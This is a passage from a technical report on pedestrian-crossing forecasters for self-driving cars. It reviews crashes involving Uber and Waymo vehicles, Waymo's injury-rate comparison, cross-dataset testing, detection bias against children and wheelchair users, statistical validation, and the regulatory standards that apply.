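In the Tempe crash, Uber's system detected the pedestrian but failed to classify her or forecast her path correctly. The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The operator was looking down, towards where she had put her phone, for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and the agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

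Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber made this assessment itself, already knowing the details of the crash.

### Santa Monica, San Francisco and Denver, 2026

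On 23 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly through the gap between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked, but hit her with its front right corner. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

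The stopped vehicles probably hid the girl until shortly before the collision, which would make occlusion the main difficulty. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its account omits when the car detected her and what path it forecast. Waymo said that the system detected the girl and slowed down (The Washington Times, 2026).

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened its own investigation with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The agency is examining whether the car drove with appropriate caution, given the school, the hour and the children nearby. A planner can take into account that children are likely to be there even when the forecaster cannot predict a child's path because the car has not detected the child.

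Driving slightly slower might have prevented the collision. The car was in a 25 mph zone, about 12 m past the end of a 15 mph zone. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) gives the contact speed as under 6 mph, a figure that appears in neither federal document. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225. If the contact speed is right, a car travelling at 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same place would have stopped before reaching her.

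Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, reports that a two-year-old fell on a crossing in San Francisco in August as a Waymo car was moving off from a stop sign. Her father pushed her stroller between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away. He believes he narrowly saved her. Waymo maintains that its sensors had detected both of them and that the car had stopped before he moved the stroller.

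A car at 10 km/h can stop in 2 m, so this one could have stopped 4 m away with or without the father's help. The car's log would show whether it began to brake before the stroller moved, but neither side's account includes the log. There is no public evidence of a detection or forecasting error.

The same month, a driver in Denver ran into the back of a Waymo car. Waymo said its car was yielding to a pedestrian (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). Police cited the human driver for following too closely. Maxwell describes the crash as a chain reaction involving three human-driven vehicles, after the Waymo car stopped suddenly in the middle of the street.

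Another driver was the legal cause of the Denver crash, but the Waymo car's stop may still have been unnecessary. Neither account includes how hard the car braked or whether the pedestrian was about to enter its path, so the crash cannot count as evidence of a false alarm.

In some other cases, a human driver hit the pedestrian first. In Los Angeles in July, a car struck a woman pushing a cart and then swerved into a Waymo car, according to Waymo (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). In Dallas in August, a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo car in the opposite lane. Police said he died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Neither report gives evidence of a forecasting error by the Waymo car.

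### Injury rates

Individual cases cannot show how often robotaxis injure pedestrians. For that, the best current figures come from Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver by the end of June 2026 in five US metropolitan areas. The company estimates how many injury crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
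|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Automated vehicles had one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles, compared with an estimated one per 2.9 million for human drivers. The automated rate is based on only seven crashes, but if the human estimate is right, the reduction is between about 84% and 97% after allowing for chance.

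That estimate comes from police records, and Waymo adjusts it upward because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the expected number would be about 63 and the reduction would still be 89%. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones, so the reduction would be smaller against attentive drivers alone. Analysts have raised another limit, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

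Waymo operates the cars, chose the method and publishes the results, so the study is not independent. Outsiders can check much of the study because the company must report its crashes to the federal regulator and offers its data for download. The method has also passed peer review. Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher, who praises the care taken to make the comparison fair.

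Needless braking is most likely to show up in rear-end collisions, where Waymo's advantage is smallest. This doesn't necessarily mean that its cars brake too often. The human figure counts every vehicle in a crash, so about half of the 169 are vehicles that ran into the one in front and half are vehicles hit from behind. If Waymo's cars almost never run into others but get hit as often as human-driven cars, they would have about 85 such crashes, close to the actual 88. The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, so it would miss a needless stop that made two following cars collide.

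The low rate for pedestrians is strong evidence about the whole system on the streets where it drives, but it cannot show how much of the benefit comes from forecasting, because the cars also have sensors on all sides and never drive drunk or distracted.

### Safeguards that do not need the forecast

A planner can slow down near places where someone might be hidden, whether or not the forecaster has anyone to forecast. Suppose a person emerges from behind a parked car, w metres to the side of the moving car's path, and heads into it at speed u. They reach the path after w/u seconds. If they appear far enough ahead, the car can stop. If they appear closer than that, the front of the car has to pass before they arrive. One or the other is always possible only if

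v ≤ 2·a·(w/u − d)

where d is the delay before braking. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the highest safe speeds are these:

| Distance to the side | Adult walking at 1.4 m/s | Child running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 25 km/h | No safe speed |
| 2.0 m | 40 km/h | 7 km/h |
| 2.5 m | 56 km/h | 14 km/h |

Driving half a metre further from the parked cars helps more than any plausible improvement in braking, but the lane may be too narrow. Driving at 25 km/h instead of 50 adds 72 seconds to each kilometre. Full protection against a running child would mean driving very slowly along every street with parked cars, so developers have to decide where the risk justifies slowing down, as it clearly does near a school at drop-off time.

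Emergency braking can act as a backup when the main forecaster is wrong, although its simple motion formulas also assume something about where the person will be. The car in Tempe had such a system from its manufacturer, Volvo, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the software took control. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. According to the NTSB, the system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

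These results are probably optimistic. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the upper limit of the system's range for pedestrians. Slowing to below 10 mph would require a reduction of more than 33 mph, but according to the report, the system can reduce speed by at most 28 mph for pedestrians.

A separate braking system also has drawbacks. Volvo and Uber had considered Volvo's braking system and Uber's driving system incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. A separate system can also raise false alarms, and because it acts late, it has to brake hard. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available while its own software was driving. It also changed its software to brake as hard as its limits allowed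 even when it could no longer avoid a collision. This adds little risk of needless braking if the software does it only when a collision is already unavoidable, but the software must still detect the person in time.

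## Testing a forecaster before it is trusted on the road

Before any record of injuries exists, a developer has to decide whether to use a new forecaster. It makes sense to start with inexpensive tests on recordings and to let the forecaster influence a real car only in the last stage. The developer should freeze the forecaster, its thresholds and the pass marks before testing, because choosing a threshold on the test data makes the result look better than it is.

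| Test, in order | Sign of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Another city's recordings | Crossing AUC near 0.5; path errors above constant velocity; probabilities that no longer match outcomes | Train on more cities; refit the probabilities on local data |
| The car's own detector and pose estimator | Much larger errors than with hand-drawn boxes in the same scenes | Train on the detector's output, mistakes included |
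| Joints hidden or misplaced | Larger errors than the same network without posture | Hide and disturb joints in training; switch to a path-only forecaster |
| Night and rain | More misses than by day, counting people the detector never found | Recordings from those conditions; lidar or thermal cameras; lower speed |
| Planner in simulation | More collisions or hard braking than with constant velocity | Forecasts that depend on the car's plan; a more cautious planner |
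| On the road, at first without control of the car | Crossings forecast too late to stop; frequent alarms for people who stay | Reproduce the fault on recordings, correct it and repeat the earlier tests |

### Another city's streets

*Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022) tested eleven crossing predictors on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. The datasets were PIE and two versions of JAAD, one with only the people who have behaviour labels and one with everyone visible. Every method lost accuracy between PIE and JAAD, and some did worse than random guesses made in proportion to the share of crossers. The ranking of the methods also changed. I3D and C3D, two general networks for recognising actions in video, did about as well as methods designed for pedestrians.

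The team's tables give exact figures for an easier test, which averages the outputs of three networks, each trained on a different one of these datasets. One of the three has therefore always been trained on the dataset used in the test. The table compares this average with a single I3D network trained and tested on the same dataset. The confidence gap is the average difference between a network's confidence in its predictions and how often they are correct.

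| Test data | AUC, same dataset | AUC, average of three | Confidence gap, same dataset | Confidence gap, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 0.72 | 0.64 | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| JAAD, people with behaviour labels | 0.56 | 0.62 | 14.3% | 8.0% |
| JAAD, everyone | 0.76 | 0.73 | 5.4% | 9.7% |

Averaging helped on the smallest dataset but made results worse on the other two. A correction fitted on one dataset can also make probabilities worse elsewhere. On JAAD with everyone visible, rescaling the scores by a fitted constant reduced the confidence gap to 3.7% for the single network, but the average of three rescaled networks had a gap of 14.2%, larger than with no correction. Developers should therefore recheck calibration in each new city.

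Vinkestijn and You provide a later test with other methods. They trained on PIE and tested on the JAAD pedestrians who have behaviour labels. PVIM, unlike TrEP, also receives keypoints. Each cell gives the AUC on PIE and then on JAAD:

| Method | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP | 0.87 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.58 | 0.87 / 0.44 | 0.83 / 0.47 |
| PVIM | 0.89 / 0.58 | 0.88 / 0.59 | 0.84 / 0.48 | 0.82 / 0.55 |
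| Vision-language model | 0.85 / 0.60 | 0.86 / 0.66 | 0.83 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.63 |

PVIM's performance dropped even though it uses posture. The team had to estimate the car's speed in JAAD from the video, but this is unlikely to explain the drop, because TrEP did equally well on PIE with estimated speeds.

These figures overstate how much performance the networks lost by changing city. The labelled people in JAAD are hard for any network to predict, and several networks trained on them reached an AUC of only about 0.70 one to two seconds ahead. Compared with those, the networks trained elsewhere lost closer to 0.1 than to 0.3 at that range. No such comparison is available at three and four seconds, and at four seconds there are also too few samples for a firm conclusion.

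The obvious remedy is more varied training data. After training on PIE and JAAD together, *TrajFusionNet+* had a usable AUC on both, but this does not show how it would do in a third city. Gesnouin and colleagues recommend first training a network on a large, varied collection of other videos. I3D had an AUC of 0.72 on PIE when it was first trained on sports videos and 0.55 when it was not. In the test with three averaged networks, the gap on PIE was smaller, with AUCs of 0.64 and 0.59, so this kind of training helps but does not replace recordings of other streets.

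### The car's own sensors, in poor conditions

In the second test, the developer runs the same scenes twice, once with hand-drawn boxes and once with the output of the car's own software. The difference between the two errors is the part that comes from perception. People the detector never finds must count as misses, because leaving them out would make a poor detector seem to add little error. The body joints need the same kind of check, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that many studies omit it.

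The third test measures how well the forecaster predicts paths when some of the pedestrian's joints are hidden. Besides hiding single joints at random, the developer should hide both legs for a second, as a parked car would, and then the whole skeleton. A forecaster fails if it does worse than a version trained without posture data. Gao and colleagues tested a network called Autobots with noisy joints, and it failed in this way until they added noise during training.

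Changes in a pedestrian's observed track can also cause forecasting mistakes, even when they are no larger than ordinary tracking errors. A developer can check for this by repeating each forecast with slightly different past positions. If the forecast switches between waiting and crossing, the car should not rely on it. Smoothing the track and training with realistic errors both help, though smoothing delays the first sign that the pedestrian is starting to cross.

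The fourth test covers darkness and rain. In the Indian recordings of Bokkasam and colleagues, the AUC of I3D fell from 0.65 by day to 0.51 at night, which is no better than guessing. The AUC of SF-GRU, a recurrent network, fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Path forecasts worsened much less, and the squared errors of two networks that use images rose by only about 5%. But all these tests used hand-drawn boxes, so a developer has to repeat them with the car's own detector.

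There is less evidence about rain. PIE contains no footage of it, and the Indian dataset includes various conditions but its published results do not separate them. Wet lenses and reflections hinder the detector, while hoods and umbrellas hide the head, which provides one of the earliest cues. Without recordings from heavy rain, a developer should not let the car drive itself in those conditions.

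### With the planner, then on the road

Simulated pedestrians have to react to the car, and some should start late, turn back halfway, follow a companion or disappear behind a vehicle. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the car in the 2023 Cruise robotaxi crash wrongly predicted that a pedestrian would be out of its way by the time it arrived, then lost track of her after another vehicle hit her.

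Distinguishing a good forecaster from a slightly better one takes many simulation runs. Gao and colleagues ran their robot simulation 288 times per forecaster, but they would have needed about 3,800 runs each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference as large as the one posture seemed to make.

The forecaster should first run on the road without controlling the car, while a person or an older system drives. The software stores each forecast and compares it with what the pedestrian did. This reveals, at no extra risk, when the forecaster failed to predict that someone would start crossing, but it cannot show how people would respond to a car that acts on the new forecasts. Trials with dummies on a closed track come next, followed by trials on public roads with a safety driver. The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed that the safety driver's attention needs monitoring too.

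### Children, wheelchair users and people with things to carry

Children are harder to detect than adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images in which annotators had labelled people's apparent age and gender. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. At night they missed 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults, although the published percentages imply that the night images contained only 71 children. Even Faster R-CNN, one of the two best detectors for adults, missed 26% of children and 5% of adults. The difference between women and men was not significant overall, but it was significant at night, when the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. Skin tone made no significant difference on average.

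The team suggests size as a likely reason. With the camera constant of 1,000 pixels, a 1.2 m tall child 23 m away appears 52 pixels high, the same as an adult 33 m away. The study left out anyone under 50 pixels high, so it does not cover children much further away than 23 m.

Failed detection and failed forecasting need separate counts because they have different remedies. Suppose a detector misses 26% of children and 5% of adults, and the forecaster then misses 10% of the crossings by people it receives, whatever their age. The car misses

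1 − 0.74 · 0.90 = 33% of children's crossings

1 − 0.95 · 0.90 = 15% of adults' crossings

All of the difference comes from the detector. Training the forecaster on more children would not remove it, and even a perfect forecaster would leave the car missing 26% and 5%. (Real figures should be lower, since a car sees each person in many images. But the images are not independent, and a child who is too small to detect in one is probably too small in the next.)

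For wheelchair users, both the detector and the pose estimator are weak. Huang, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *WheelPose*, collected 2,464 images of wheelchair users from online videos and tested a standard network that finds people and their joints. They then trained it further on 70,000 computer-generated images of wheelchair users. The table gives the average precision, in percent:

| Task | Before | After |
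|---|---|---|
| Finding the person, all sizes | 35 | 69 |
| Finding the person, medium-sized figures | 3 | 60 |
| Locating the joints, large figures | 65 | 69 |
| Locating the joints, medium-sized figures | 6 | 35 |

The original network worked well when wheelchair users faced the camera, but when they were turned away, it sometimes placed their legs on the wheels or on the upper body. Medium-sized figures matter most for braking. By the usual definition, they cover between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels, which would put a wheelchair user roughly 8 to 24 m from the car. The images show daily activities and sport, not traffic, so the percentages may differ on a street.

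With the extra training, the share of ankles in about the right place rose from 44% to 78%, but for hips it fell from 80% to 65%, probably because the wheelchair hides them. A forecaster that measures every joint from the hip would pass the hip error on to all the other joints. In a similar test in *SAFER-Activities* (2026), a dataset on falls and everyday activities, wheelchair users' knees, ankles and head were the hardest joints to locate. Versions of ViTPose, the estimator used for SGNetPose+, did best.

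Neither study forecast paths, so the effect of these errors on a forecast is still unmeasured, but there is reason to expect one. In Gao and colleagues' network, attention fell mostly on the arms and legs, and a version with only those eight joints was nearly as accurate as one with the whole body (an ADE of 0.92 m against 0.90 m). A wheelchair user sets off without taking a step, so a network that has learned to treat a step as the sign of setting off may forecast that they will stay when they are already moving.

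Walking aids and loads cause other problems. In their review, Zhang and colleagues list canes, walkers, pushchairs, umbrellas and luggage as objects that change the body's outline or hide its middle, and warn that software may treat the person as background. The best-known misclassification of this kind was of the Tempe victim, who was pushing a bicycle. Even a correctly detected person may not move as the forecaster predicts. Someone who walks at 0.8 m/s with a walking frame needs 4.4 seconds to cross a 3.5 m lane, so a forecaster that assumes 1.4 m/s would put their exit from the lane almost two seconds too early. A pushchair that reaches a metre ahead of the parent enters the lane 0.7 seconds before the parent does, which a forecast of the parent's position alone would miss.

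Computer-generated images can fill some of the gaps in training data, but the test needs real people from each group and should report results for detection, joint positions and forecasts separately. Until those results exist, the forecaster can ignore posture and the planner can leave more room whenever the car detects a mobility aid or the pose estimate is uncertain.

### How many crossings are enough?

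A developer who wants to show that the forecaster misses fewer than one crossing in 1,000 first has to define a miss. One possible definition is a crossing probability that was still below the braking threshold 1.7 seconds before the person entered the lane. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent crossing starts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this chance falls to 5% when

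n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 starts without a miss are therefore enough for 95% confidence. With one miss, the developer needs about 4,740 starts, and with two, about 6,300.

PIE cannot provide this evidence. Its usual split, described in *Learning Trajectory-Conditioned Relations to Predict Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2023), puts 719 of the 1,842 pedestrians in the test set. If 28% of them cross in front of the car, as in the whole dataset, there are about 200 crossings to test on. Even if a forecaster predicted all 200, we could conclude only that its miss rate is probably below 1.5%.

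The starts also have to be independent, but pedestrians often move in groups. Of the roughly 5,000 people in the Indian dataset, Bokkasam and colleagues count only about 1,800 who were moving alone. If people cross in threes and the forecaster gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong, 3,000 crossers count as only 1,000 independent starts.

A forecaster is likely to pass the test only if it is much better than the limit. One that misses one crossing in 2,000 meets the requirement but has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 starts without a miss. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true miss rate of about one in 28,000.

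A company with a fleet can collect 3,000 crossings fairly quickly. PIE's cars recorded about 85 an hour in central Toronto, so 35 hours of similar driving would be enough, although crossings that start from a standstill are rarer. Small groups of pedestrians are harder to cover. If one crosser in 300 used a wheelchair, collecting 3,000 of their crossings would take more than 10,000 hours. Simulation can add cases, but its results depend on how closely the simulated people behave like real ones.

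### What the rules require

The main standards set no maximum miss rate for pedestrian forecasts. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but cannot handle a situation, such as when a forecaster fails to predict that a wheelchair user will start to cross. The standard requires developers to search for such situations and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but lets them choose how to measure that risk and where to set the limit.

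IEEE 2846, also from 2022, covers the assumptions that a safety model makes about other road users, such as how fast a pedestrian could move or change direction. It lists the kinds of assumption a model needs but does not set their values, which can greatly limit a car's speed. By the formula used earlier for hidden pedestrians, a car that assumed anyone 1 m from its path might set off at 1.4 m/s at any moment could pass them at no more than 9 km/h. A developer who finds this too slow has to argue that some of these starts are not reasonably foreseeable, and a forecaster with known error rates could support that argument.

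UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, comes closest to explicitly covering pedestrian forecasting. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, and the argument must cover how the vehicle predicts what other road users will do. It has no pass mark either, and following it is voluntary unless a regulator or customer demands it.

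The United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, effective from January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One regulation, numbered 185 in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other is a global technical regulation, which each country has to turn into its own law. The proposal for the global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires a safety management system, a safety case, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. These requirements apply to the whole driving system, and the summary mentions no separate limit for pedestrian forecasts.

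An older UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, includes an explicit pedestrian test in which the car must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. This test may demand little of a forecaster, because a constant-velocity model predicts best when the person is already walking steadily into the lane. A test for posture and social cues would need a person who stands at the kerb and then either starts to cross or stays there.

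In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), a UN official says that Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US have all endorsed the new rules. Their own regulations still differ. The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, which include a safety management system and reports on vehicles in use. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator investigates and can order recalls afterwards. A company in any of these places could submit a forecaster's results on predicting when pedestrians start to cross, on false alarms and on different groups of pedestrians as evidence, but it would largely have to set the acceptable limits itself.

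### Watching the forecaster in service

The UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service, report on their performance and fit a data storage system, as Xinhua describes. For the forecaster, the useful record is each forecast with its probabilities, the car's plan at that moment, and what the pedestrian did next. The manufacturer can then check calibration and misses by city, time of day, weather and group.

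Monitoring needs a limit that triggers action. If a fleet meets 10,000 crossing starts a month and the accepted miss rate is one in 1,000, about 10 misses a month are normal. Chance alone would produce 20 or more in about 0.35% of months, so a month with 20 justifies an investigation, and perhaps lower speeds until the investigation is finished. Injuries are too rare to reveal a moderate decline in the forecaster's performance within months.

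The logs contain no forecast for a person the detector never found. To find such misses, the company can trace people who were first detected very close to the car back through the stored images, and it can have reviewers check a random sample of the video. The car's own braking also makes false alarms hard to count, because when the car stops for someone who then crosses, nobody can tell whether that person would have crossed if it had kept going. People whom the car passed without slowing are easier to judge, but most of them were forecast not to cross.

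A software update can invalidate earlier test results even if the forecaster itself does not change. A new pose estimator may place the hips a few centimetres higher, or detect fewer joints at night, giving the forecaster input it has never trained on. The tests on recordings and in simulation are easy enough to repeat after every update to any part of the software.
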